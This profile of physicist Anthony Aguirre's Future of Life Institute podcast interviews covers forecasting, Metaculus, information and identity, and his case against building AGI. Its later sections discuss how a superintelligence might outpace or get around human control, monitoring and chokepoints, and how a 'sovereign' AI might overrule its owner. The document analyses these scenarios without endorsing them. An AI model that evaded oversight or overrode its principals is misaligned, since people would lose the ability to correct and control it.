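# Anthony Aguirre on the Future of Life Institute Podcast

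## Who Anthony Aguirre is, and what the interviews cover

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the head of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. Aguirre has been a regular guest on FLI's podcast. The earlier interviews are mostly about forecasting, physics and the self. In the two most recent, which are about AI, Aguirre argues against building machines that replace people.

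Aguirre took a PhD at Harvard and spent time at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before moving to Santa Cruz, and now holds a chair in the physics of information there. Silicon Flatirons' speaker profile, *Anthony Aguirre*, lists research ranging from black holes and the foundations of quantum mechanics to inflationary cosmology (the study of a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe). Aguirre co-founded FLI in 2014. Aguirre also helped to start the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, and Metaculus, a website that collects and combines many people's probability forecasts.

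Aguirre has appeared on FLI's podcast at least ten times:

- 30 December 2016: Aguirre joins other founders and staff to look back on the year in FLI's *FLI 2016*.
- 31 July 2017: Ariel Conn talks to Aguirre and the AI researcher Andrew Critch about forecasting.
- 21 December 2018: Conn asks Aguirre and five other guests what they hope for, in FLI's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*.
- 31 October 2019: Lucas Perry takes over from Conn with FLI's *Cosmological Koans*, about Aguirre's book of that name.
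- 28 December 2019: Perry interviews the staff in FLI's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team*, and Aguirre describes working on AI policy.
- 31 January 2020: Perry and Aguirre return to physics and the self in FLI's *Identity, Information & the Nature of Reality with Anthony Aguirre*.
- 8 January 2021: Aguirre speaks about "AI loyalty" in FLI's *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction*.
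- 9 February 2022: Perry, about to leave as host, presents a competition in FLI's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*.
- 13 March 2025: Gus Docker, the present host, introduces Aguirre as FLI's executive director in FLI's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, on the essay of the same name.
- 11 May 2026: Docker and Aguirre, by now FLI's CEO, discuss the essay series "A Better Path for AI" in "Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements". The Future of Life Institute summarises it as a case against races to replace people.

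### Who is asking the questions

Perry was FLI's project manager while hosting, and *Gus Docker*, an FLI staff profile, lists Docker as the podcast's host and director. In 2025 and 2026, Docker was therefore interviewing the head of the organisation that produces the show about proposals the organisation wants governments to adopt. Ian Rusconi, who produced the episodes in 2019, told listeners that editing out pauses and verbal stumbles could halve a recording before any content was cut, and that digressions were often cut as well.

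The interviews are still good evidence of what Aguirre thinks, since he often explains his views at length and includes his doubts, but they are poor evidence that his ideas have survived a determined critic. Perry argues back, sometimes for pages of transcript, but mostly about the wave function and the self, topics on which FLI has no policy to defend.

Aguirre has also talked to interviewers outside FLI, including Spencer Greenberg on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Filan (2025) recorded a short conversation with him at an AI alignment workshop. Interviewers from outside FLI are not necessarily sceptical of it, and Filan opened by praising FLI as one of the field's oldest and most prominent organisations.

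### Choosing a destination

Conn recorded the six guests of December 2018 separately and spliced their answers together, so they don't respond to one another. Aguirre begins by describing technology as a way for people to get what they want. Vaccines and better farming do that and little else. Landmines also serve a purpose, for a country facing invasion, but once they exist they are easy to misuse. The cases Aguirre finds hardest are addictive drugs, gambling, sugary food and certain online platforms, which people choose in the moment and regret later. Human appetites evolved when sugar was scarce, but industry now supplies it in abundance. Aguirre leaves open whether a person who eats cake is right to want it at the time or right to regret it an hour later.

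Aguirre's more distinctive idea is that inventions can ease social problems that persuasion has failed to solve. He expects people a century or two from now to find meat-eating bizarre, but thinks a cheap, tasty substitute would get them there much faster than moral argument. He thinks a far better battery would similarly speed progress on climate change. He therefore suggests starting with a social problem, asking what device would make it easy to solve, and then looking for that device. His goal is a wiser and fairer culture, and he values more gadgets and a higher GDP only as means to it.

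Aguirre also complained that people keep calling for a conversation about what the future should look like but never have it. The 2022 contest was an attempt to start that conversation. FLI offered up to $100,000 in prizes for detailed, appealing and plausible worlds set in 2045. Entrants had to supply a year-by-year timeline, short stories, answers to set questions and a piece of art or other media. They had to assume that artificial general intelligence, which FLI defined for the contest as AI at least as good as a human at every task, had existed for at least five years, and that there had been no major war or global catastrophe. They also had to explain how people had kept control of the technology.

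As evidence that the method works, Aguirre cites a similar exercise in 2019. It produced the idea of AI loyalty, which holds that an AI assistant owes its user the kind of duty a lawyer owes a client. Two published papers followed. This is only one success, and it was reported by an organiser. Aguirre was inviting people to imagine a good world with AGI only three years before publishing an essay against building it. The contest rules included the assumption that the control problem had a solution, but no reason to expect one.

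### Reality as information

*Cosmological Koans* is a book of physics riddles loosely modelled on the koans that Zen teachers set their students. A seventeenth-century journey from Italy to Kyoto links the riddles, and a commentary on the physics follows each one. In both of Perry's interviews about the book, Aguirre keeps returning to the claim that reality consists of information, which he means fairly literally.

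The argument starts from quantum mechanics. In classical physics, a particle has a definite position and speed, which a measurement reveals. In quantum mechanics, as Aguirre explains it, an object's state amounts to a list of questions that have definite answers. For an electron, the list is very short. If a physicist asks a question on the list, such as whether the electron's spin points along a certain axis, the result is certain, and asking again immediately gives the same result. Asking any other question gives a result that depends on chance, and the measurement disturbs the electron. A physicist who prepares an electron in the laboratory knows which questions are on its list, but one who comes across an electron outside the laboratory can't find out, because a wrong guess changes the electron.

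You can learn that a cup is solid, that it is brown, and that it has dregs of coffee in it. If you continued until there was nothing more to learn, you would have specified its quantum state. Aguirre contends that in quantum mechanics you reach only the most refined answers, with no stuff underneath, whereas in the classical picture those answers would describe little bits of stuff. In his view, the cup is "properties all the way down", and even an electron is a small bundle of properties, such as a certain mass and spin.

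Information here has an exact meaning. Take all the ways a system could be. If every one of them is equally likely, a description of the system contains no information; the more a description favours some possibilities over others, the more it contains. For N possibilities with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the amount in bits is

log₂ N − H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, so Aguirre's quantity is how far uncertainty falls below its maximum. In Aguirre's examples, an unrolled die carries zero information, but once it has landed on three, the description carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A binary digit with a 75% chance of being zero carries about 0.19 of a bit. "There is a cup on my desk" carries an enormous amount, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of about 10²⁵ atoms would count as a cup.

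Information defined this way does not add up as matter does. "The die shows three" gives information about a roll, but a list of all six possible results does not. Aguirre's favourite illustration is Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book. Each volume is full of characters, but the library as a whole gives a reader no information, because that requires picking out a particular book.

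Perry's best objection was that the wave function of the whole universe, the mathematical object that encodes its quantum state, must already contain tables and chairs, since it gives rise to the creatures who think in terms of them. Aguirre replied that it gives rise to every other possibility equally, and that nothing in it marks out this particular table, here and now, as brown. Those facts appear only from a vantage point inside the universe. In that sense, a limited observer has more information than an all-seeing one. Aguirre goes on to conclude that observers help to create reality, because they create information and information is reality. FLI's October 2019 interview includes a blunt statement of this argument.

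The argument is weakest in its use of the word "create". Aguirre holds that an amount of information belongs to somebody's description of a thing, and uses "created" and "gathered" interchangeably in the example of turning round to see where a pillar is. If looking only gathers information, the pillar was there all along, and the example gives no reason to think that looking makes reality. The stronger reading depends on the earlier claim that there is nothing behind the answers, which is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that the experiments don't require. Aguirre partly concedes this. Aguirre told Perry that other physicists would call the particles and fields the objective description and the rest approximation, and that in practice the two ways of talking hardly differ.

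### What makes something more or less objective

Aguirre sees a continuum between the objective and the subjective, with no sharp line dividing them. He therefore thinks it is a badly framed question to ask whether cups are real, given how much they depend on the people who use them. He places the laws of physics and pi near the objective end, an itch near the subjective end, and a cup somewhere between. A thing's position depends on how widely agents share the relevant categories across space and time. Cups are fairly objective by that test, though the category is no older than humanity.

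Perry doubted that money becomes more objective, rather than just more widely shared, when more people use it. Aguirre asked what else "more objective" could mean, and Perry had no answer. But Aguirre then allowed that the laws of physics were objective before anyone knew them, which is a serious concession because nobody shared them then. One repair would be to count the agents who *would* arrive at a category if they existed. Aguirre comes close to this when discussing mathematics. A computer could produce true theorems endlessly, but nearly all of them would be worthless. Humans picked out Pythagoras's theorem as worth knowing, and that choice was human even though the theorem was always true. Aguirre suspects that other intelligent species would notice at least some of the same mathematics, but says it is very hard to explain why.

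Aguirre is firmer on a related point, that being more objective does not make something truer or better. The things people care about most are subjective, and he would worry about anyone who respected only the laws of physics.

### Identity, in people and in machines

One koan takes place in Shanghai in 1620. A traveller inspects a ship made almost entirely of patches, some of them on top of other patches, and the mate says it is the same ship it always was. The traveller then looks at a scar on one arm and wonders about that too. Human bodies replace most of their matter over the years, so Aguirre argues that what makes someone the same person is much more the form than the material.

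This view works tolerably for ships, but it runs into trouble with people as soon as their form can be copied. Suppose a machine builds an exact duplicate of you across the room and then destroys the original. Should you be afraid? What if the duplicate appears a billion years later, on the other side of the universe? If form were all that mattered, both copies would have an equal claim to be you, which doesn't help you decide whether to step into the machine. Aguirre offers no solution and was not sure that the informational view helped much with the problem. In January 2020, Aguirre told FLI's listeners "I feel no less confused" after all the work on the identity of objects.

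The puzzle matters in practice because societies have attached rights to the combination of one mind, one self, one brain and one body, which until now have gone together. Aguirre expects technology to separate them. A fast enough link between two brains might merge two selves into one, and software that has a concept of itself and a history could be copied and reset at will. Society could try to forbid such things, as the makers of *Star Wars* in effect did by giving each robot one body and one mind, but Aguirre doubts that humanity has the foresight or the coordination to do so. The alternative is a new account of what deserves moral regard, and in 2020 Aguirre saw nobody seriously working on one.

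Perry suggested that a future science of consciousness could weigh beings by the quality of their experience. Aguirre asked how it would treat a being that is aware but feels nothing good or bad, and whether a lifetime of eating candy bars should outrank a less pleasant but more fulfilling one. Aguirre tentatively suggested finding value in the rich picture of the world that each individual builds from a particular standpoint, but immediately objected that young children have simple pictures of the world and it would be monstrous to value them less. Aguirre said that every measurable trait varies from person to person, so equal human worth may have to be an axiom that people choose, and that a society that dropped it would be frightening.

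It is also hard to tell whether a machine is conscious. In humans, intelligence, consciousness, a sense of self and the capacity to suffer come together. Aguirre sees no guarantee that they will in AI, and he finds some promise in this, since a machine without a self might be a perfect altruist. People judge that a dog is happy by analogy, relying on a shared evolutionary past, but engineers can build a machine that wags its tail without feeling anything. Aguirre predicts that people will attribute feelings to machines that have none, and later deny them to machines that do.

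Perry worried that humans might cling to their own arbitrary identities and so never create better minds than theirs. Aguirre replied in October 2019 that society should wait, because the chance of getting such questions right would be close to zero if machine capability rose hugely within years or even decades. He wanted society to build useful AI and enjoy the benefits "for a good long time", under a "fairly strict upper limit" on how intelligent and powerful the systems could become. He said this more than five years before *Keep the Future Human*, and his reason was more that people did not yet know what they ought to value than that machines might seize control.

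## What makes a good forecast, and what Metaculus adds

Whether machines will improve hugely within a few years or only over several decades is a forecasting question. Two years before Aguirre urged society to wait, Conn interviewed him and Critch for Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). Critch had traded shares by algorithm at Jane Street Capital before turning to AI safety. In the interview, Aguirre gives four marks of a good prediction.

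A good forecast should be specific enough that everyone can later agree on whether the thing happened. It should be probabilistic, because a plain "it will rain" means 51% to one listener and 90% to another. It should also be precise, which for Aguirre means that the probabilities are close to 0 or 100%. Someone who answers 50% to everything is never badly wrong but isn't much use. Finally, it should be well calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 things a forecaster rates at 90% happen.

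There is a tradeoff between precision and calibration. Anyone can be precise by calling everything nearly certain or nearly impossible, and Aguirre says anyone can be calibrated by calling everything 50%. Strictly, that works only if half the events happen. In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, Aguirre (2016) gives the example of people who were sure they would win a $1.5 billion lottery, which made them extremely precise but terribly calibrated. A good blackjack player has excellent calibration but poor precision. Calibration is more useful if you can have only one, because it lets an insurer set sensible premiums without knowing which driver will crash.

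Critch accepted the list but corrected the last item, since calibration is a property of the predictor, not of a single prediction. If you are 90% sure that John will be late and he turns up early, you were more wrong than someone who said 50% and less wrong than someone who said 99%, but it takes a whole set of predictions to tell whether you are calibrated. Critch also thought people undervalue the first item. A claim that comes due at five o'clock tomorrow prompts you to check it, and after enough checks you might learn that you exaggerate John's unreliability whenever you are angry with him.

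### Eclipses, weather and share prices

Conn suggested that eclipses are easier to predict than weather because there are better data. Critch disagreed, since there are plenty of weather data, and attributed the difference to the lack of a weather forecasting method that people have learned to trust. Aguirre explained more exactly that both forecasts use the same method. Forecasters measure the starting conditions, apply known physical laws, and repeat the calculation from slightly different starting points to get a spread of outcomes. For an eclipse, the spread stays tiny even a thousand years ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow into large ones. Better knowledge of the physics would not prevent this. Finer measurements and simulations can extend accurate forecasts by a few days, but Aguirre ruled out accurate forecasts two weeks or a month ahead.

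Share prices are hard to predict for a different reason. A price is already a forecast, and anyone who sees that a share is too cheap buys it, which raises the price and corrects the error. Critch's trader makes money by correctly believing, over a great many trades, that a share has a 51% chance of rising when everyone else believes 50.5%.

Critch warned against concluding from this that the world is generally unpredictable. He was confident that there would be a traffic jam on the way into San Francisco the next morning, though he had no idea where any one driver was going. He could even predict that between 45% and 55% of Apple's one-second price moves over the next month would be upward, because nobody was betting on that, so nothing in the market worked against it. Aguirre agreed, and compared this to air in a room, which behaves simply as a whole even though its individual molecules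 are practically impossible to follow.

AI has some of both. In 2017 Aguirre thought funding and computing power followed trends smooth enough to extrapolate, so three more doublings would give eight times the computing power. Critch wanted to know what produces a trend before trusting it. Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in chip performance, came from engineers shrinking components, which can't continue forever. Critch also recommended working backwards through a timeline. If you expect the first human-level AI to come from a whole-brain scan in 2090, then in 2080 people would have nearly complete scans and nearly enough hardware. You would have to explain why nobody had yet built something equally intelligent from the parts of the brain they already understood.

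### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Aguirre recommended the stock market for valuing a company and NASA for predicting an eclipse. Metaculus is for questions that no such institution answers. While a question was open, the site showed the median of everyone's forecasts, which Aguirre said was better than almost every individual in the crowd. Aguirre and colleagues withheld a more carefully calculated figure until the question closed so that users wouldn't simply copy it. That figure gave extra weight to people with good records and corrected for known overconfidence.

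His example of overconfidence is that when people say 95%, the thing happens about 80% of the time. A standard way to measure the damage is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If a forecaster says p and such events really happen with frequency q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

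With p at 0.95 and q at 0.8, that comes to 0.1825. Replacing every 95% with 80% lowers it to 0.16. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. The correction helps because it removes (p − q)², the penalty for bad calibration, which is 0.0225 here. The other term on the right-hand side of the formula, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty in the events themselves, which changing the forecasts can't remove. In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus staff found that recalibrating AI forecasters improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a gain of similar size.

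In a later description of its methods, Metaculus called the running median the Community Prediction, and said that its more sophisticated figure also "extremises", which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. This can be right even if it is also right to turn one person's 95% into 80%, which moves the forecast the other way. One person tends to be overconfident, but if ten people each reach 70% from a different piece of evidence, someone who had all the evidence should be surer than 70%.

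Every such correction assumes that people will keep making the same kinds of errors. Critch raised the related problem that a crowd has little wisdom on a hard question its members have been too busy to think about. He gave the example of human extinction, saying that very few people he knew had ever thought about it for 30 minutes at a stretch.

### Who forecasts well

Aguirre says that forecasting is a lasting skill. On Metaculus, the people who had done well up to a given date kept doing better than the rest, which luck alone wouldn't produce. He also cited the Good Judgment Project, part of a US intelligence research programme, as evidence that people can learn the skill and keep it.

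Single tournaments are too noisy to settle this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares the spring and summer rounds of the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. Two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. But only 54 people had answered more than three-quarters of the spring questions, and if they were all equally good, about two of the top ten would repeat by luck. Metaculus's Pros, whom the site counts among its best forecasters, provide better evidence. They rank above the Community Prediction on the site's running leaderboard, as we would expect if choosing forecasters by their record works better than taking everyone's median.

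Aguirre also says that knowing a subject is not enough to forecast well. He has studied black holes for years, but if asked how many citations a new black-hole paper would get, he would expect to lose to someone with no physics background who had tracked how citation counts grow. The psychologist Philip Tetlock met the same problem in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that distinguished analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going.

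On AI, though, the specialists have done better than the generalists. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports the same pattern in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The misses he lists include a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. By Critch's rule, one such miss proves nothing, since things rated at 5% should happen one time in twenty, but a run of misses in the same direction, year after year, is much harder to excuse.

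Aguirre wanted forecasters to have both kinds of ability and called subject knowledge "somewhat necessary", so none of this refutes him. But it is a reason not to rely only on good general forecasters for questions about AI.

### People against machines

In 2017 Aguirre called people "the best prediction machines, by far, that exist". This was still true in the middle of 2025. Metaculus compares a team of its Pros with a team of the best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 points a question in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

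So "by far" no longer holds, and "best" is in doubt. The Pros still took the top four individual places in the summer. But de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five bots in the top ten of the summer Cup in August, a year after writing that language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots. In November, Alexander went further and wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions.

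The Pros use language models too, so the contest isn't purely between people and machines. Aguirre's point about choosing good forecasters also holds for bots. The ten best bots almost matched the Pros, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Nobody has shown that machines will become much better forecasters than people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the remaining uncertainty is chance. Equal performance by AI and people is consistent with their prediction. The next two years should settle the question, according to Astral Codex Ten.

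Aguirre ended the 2017 interview by saying that nearly every decision rests on a prediction of what each choice would lead to, so better predictions should mean wiser decisions. Such predictions are conditional, because they estimate what would happen if we made a particular choice. But Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his report.

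### Saying that AGI is near

When the founders of Metaculus began adding questions about AI, they worried about what would happen if the forecasts were good. Aguirre said in 2017 that if the site convinced him superintelligence was very likely within ten years, he would want to think hard about how governments and companies would react before "shouting that information from the rooftops".

Critch advised anyone holding such a forecast to tell three people whose judgement they trusted, then a slightly larger circle, rather than write a blog post right away. A software firm does the same when it tries a new feature on a few users first in case it crashes the network. He applied this advice to any idea with even a 1% chance of causing extinction. If 100 people each release an idea with that 1% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 63%. But he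 warned against assuming that nobody else was about to make the same prediction.

Eight years later, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued against building AGI, partly on the basis of short timelines. He wrote that "expert predictors with proven track-records" give a 25% probability to AGI within one to two years and 50% within two to five, and cited two Metaculus questions.

The change is defensible. By 2025 the leaders of AI companies were saying publicly that AGI was a few years off, so a forecast would have revealed little. Metaculus had also been publishing dates since 2020. Its users now expect the first "weakly general" AI in 2027 and the first superintelligence about 28 months later. That public forecast is very close to the one Aguirre had worried about. But Aguirre also writes that nations feel compelled to race because they fear a rival will get there first, and telling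 them they are two years from the goal may speed up the race.

The numbers match their source fairly well. Three months before the essay, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. Shortly before the essay came out, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026. The description of the forecasters is less accurate. These were Community Predictions, the median forecasts of about 1,500 people who had chosen to answer, rather than the figure that gives extra weight to forecasters with good records. The general AI forecast also gave a 25% chance of arrival after April 2038, which is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's statement that the vast majority of experts no longer find "decades away" tenable.

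Both dates then moved later, then earlier again. In late October 2025, the median was October 2027 on the weaker question and June 2033 on the stronger one. Anthony (2020) had opened the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, under a first name only. Earlier in 2026, the Metaculus median for the weaker question was June 2028. The latest medians are 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stronger one, and both questions are still open. The middle half of the distribution for the stronger question runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

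The larger difficulty is how the two questions define AGI. The weaker one requires a single system to do several things that a typical college graduate finds easy, including passing a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) and scoring at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. The stronger one has four requirements, which Longterm Wiki summarises as a Turing test, robotics, and high scores on a general knowledge benchmark and a programming benchmark. The Turing test lasts two hours, with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and the robotics test is to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

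Aguirre's "full" AGI is a system that can do roughly everything the best human experts can do with their minds, unaided, such as running a company. A program could pass every Metaculus test and still be unable to run a company, since all the tests are short, or it could run a company and fail the Ferrari test. Aguirre and Metaculus also use "weak" differently. He lists OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both already on sale, as examples of weak AGI, but no system had yet met the criteria of the Metaculus question with almost the same name.

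Recent accuracy doesn't settle whose timeline to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### The table of missing capabilities

The essay also includes Aguirre's own forecasts. A table lists fifteen abilities in which mid-2024 AI systems fell short of human experts. For nearly all of them, it gives the odds that AI will reach human level by each of three routes: scaling up current methods, adding known techniques, or inventing new ones. The odds are 10%, 85% and 5% for planning, and 5%, 10% and 85% for sentience. Aguirre concludes that AI is on track to broadly exceed human intelligence through scaling or known techniques.

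The table does well on two of his four criteria for a good forecast. It is probabilistic, although the probabilities for reasoning (95%, 5% and 5%) add up to 105%. Many rows are also precise, with a probability of 85% or more for a single route.

The table isn't specific, because it gives no dates and no tests. It forecasts how AI will reach "human level", but elsewhere in the essay Aguirre argues that no such level exists, because people differ so much. The routes also overlap. He regards reasoning as essentially solved and credits long written chains of thought and retraining, which sound like known techniques, but he puts the 95% on scaling. Two honest judges could disagree about which column was correct. And because the three figures are meant to add up to 100%, the table leaves out the possibility that AI never reaches human level.

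The table gives no way to settle its rows, so nobody can check whether it was well calibrated. Aguirre had used a better method in 2016. To estimate the risk of a nuclear war, he broke one path to it into smaller questions, such as whether there would be significant ethnic Russian protests in Estonia within five years, and whether ten or more demonstrators would die in them. He could have done something similar for planning. According to a note in the 2025 essay, a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. A list of such tasks, a pass mark and a date would have turned the planning row into a question that Metaculus could score.

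## Why Aguirre would stop short of AGI, and what to build instead

Aguirre argued against building AGI in November 2023, in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, and at greater length in March 2025, in *Keep the Future Human*. In 2023 he called the thing to avoid "superhuman general-purpose AI". The later essay keeps that phrase as a synonym for full AGI, but Aguirre mostly uses a second definition.

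### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre uses AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence. Autonomy means acting without much oversight, generality means breadth and the ability to pick up new tasks, and intelligence means competence at mental work. He believes that only humans currently have a high level of all three, and that a machine that did too could replace a person outright.

In an appendix, Aguirre sorts real systems by these properties. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, counts as intelligent because it matches experts at its one task. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is general, but Aguirre rates it below expert level and doesn't count it as autonomous.

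Aguirre's classification of the self-driving car doesn't hold. A narrow system counts as intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best, so a car that drives as well as a professional has two of the properties. GPT-4 is a more serious problem for the classification. The appendix defines autonomy to include any system that "can easily be made to perform" long tasks alone. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, a programmer had built AutoGPT, a loop that kept feeding the model's output back to it as its next instructions. GPT-4 didn't count as autonomous because it was bad at long tasks, and Aguirre agrees that incompetence, more than design, had kept such systems tool-like. If so, a general model may become autonomous simply by getting better.

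### Why companies and governments race

Aguirre thinks companies want AGI, and not merely better software, because it can replace workers one for one. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and much of that pays for labour. He thinks employers will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, although workers won't pay that much for a tool that makes them more productive. He also believes generals are asking how to get AGI first, even though their governments talk about growth and science.

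His evidence about companies is better than his evidence about generals. He points to Y Combinator, a start-up investor, which openly asked for businesses that automate jobs entirely, and he vouches for what executives say in private. He writes that "there is no doubt" about the generals, but cites nobody. He does cite a US congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, but says its report hardly justified the idea.

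Aguirre sees four ways for such a race to end: the racers stop, by agreement or because someone makes them; one of them wins and stops the others; they destroy each other's capacity to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Getting AGI first wins nothing unless you can also prevent everyone else from getting it, and a nuclear-armed rival that expects to be stopped has a strong reason to attack. Aguirre takes hope from the late cold war, when both sides understood that nuclear winter would ruin an attacker even without retaliation.

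This reasoning requires governments to believe that AGI would be decisive, since they might tolerate a rival that merely got richer. So a lot depends on how far and how fast AGI would surpass human ability.

### From AGI to superintelligence

By definition, AGI could do AI research at least as well as the best people. It could therefore design a better version of itself, which could do the same. Aguirre thinks a slower form of this loop is already running. New hardware takes years, a new model one or two years, AI-generated training data months, and AI-written tools days or weeks. He gives no timescale for the last stage, in which systems improve themselves without human help.

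The published objections were not written in response to Aguirre. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that major breakthroughs need experiments lasting months or years, so any intelligence explosion would be slow. But the paper allows for short timescales where the crucial tests are digital and fast. AI research is among the most digital kinds of research, though Aguirre's own list of bottlenecks includes training runs and the hardware cycle.

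Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that AI safety researchers are generally much less convinced than the book's camp that a single AI will rapidly become too capable for anyone to control. Many of these researchers still think AI has a real chance of taking over.

Aguirre wrote in 2025 that people could still stop the runaway, especially if AGI had few owners and they felt no pressure to race. He is more pessimistic in *Control Inversion*, a later essay about how superintelligent AI would take power away from the people who build it. He argues there that AGI would lead to superintelligence much faster than people commonly assume, because even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves.

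His argument depends heavily on this premise. He concedes that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable even if it were autonomous, since the world already more or less manages plenty of clever people. If AI stayed at that level for decades, the case against AGI would rest on jobs, war and concentrated power, which are serious worries but closer to problems that governments have handled before.

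### A fern in charge of General Motors

If a chief executive's entire staff worked a hundred times faster than the boss, even a devoted staff would have to decide nearly everything alone. *Control Inversion* uses a ratio of fifty, at which a year of the company's business would feel to the boss like a week. The staff might also understand things the boss never could. Aguirre compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do whatever the fern wanted, it would make no difference.

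Aguirre supports the comparison with the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. In Aguirre's rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. To put it more exactly, suppose that D different disturbances can hit a system and that its regulator has R possible responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

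number of distinct outcomes ≥ D / R.

With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, the regulator can't narrow the result to fewer than 10 outcomes. It would need 100 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

Much depends on that "if". A thermostat with two settings can control the temperature of a room containing roughly 10²⁷ molecules, because almost nothing about how individual molecules move affects the temperature. Similarly, Ashby's law requires people to match a superintelligence only in the ways that affect the outcomes they care about, and it doesn't specify how many such ways there are.

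*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people needn't approve every action if they limit a system's permissions, monitor it automatically and test their emergency procedures. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that the immediate danger is AI control of critical infrastructure, however intelligent the AI is. An AI that talked someone into helping it would still have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints.

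Aguirre answers that the air in a room isn't trying to get out. The first of three arguments in *Control Inversion* is that control sets people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, and that they should expect to lose to it, whatever restrictions they start with. The paper on chokepoints acknowledges that its measures can't stop an agent that gets around them before anyone responds and acts as soon as it has control. The remaining disagreement is about whether people could keep a much cleverer system from ever reaching that position, and neither side has evidence from a system of that kind.

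AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre responds by returning to his fern analogy. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover seems to work, but the company ends up doing what the fern wants only as far as its leaders happen to care about children and ferns. The analogy is weaker as an argument because engineers can train and test each new model before they rely on it, which a first-grader can't do with a second-grader.

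Aguirre is also less certain than the fern analogy suggests. He writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but explains in a note that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematics, and that a very different kind of system might have provable safety properties. *Control Inversion* allows for the same possibility with formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and expand gradually. Building AI this way would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. So the claim is that nobody could control a superintelligence built the way companies build AI now.

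### Why solving alignment would not be enough

Alignment means getting an AI to do what we want, and Aguirre asks who "we" are. An obedient AI serves its user or owner, while a sovereign one acts on its own view of the common good. Suppose engineers could build either kind perfectly.

An obedient AGI would carry out its owner's orders, including orders to watch a population or replace a workforce, so rival powers would have good reason to fear it. A sovereign AGI would sometimes refuse orders, as ChatGPT does when asked to help make poison. Even if it were right to refuse every time, its owner would not control it, because it could overrule them.

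People can also lose control without an AI refusing anything. For example, a military commander facing an enemy with AI-enhanced command starts to rely on an AI adviser. The advice is good so often that the commander's job eventually becomes clicking "yes, go ahead". Competition puts anyone who stops to check at a disadvantage. This is close to the second argument of *Control Inversion*, that the gap in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless even if alignment were perfect. The third argument is that races, economic pressure to delegate and the spread of AI systems would undermine whatever controls people devised. The newsletter Import AI concluded that humanity could survive and still find that it had given its power away.

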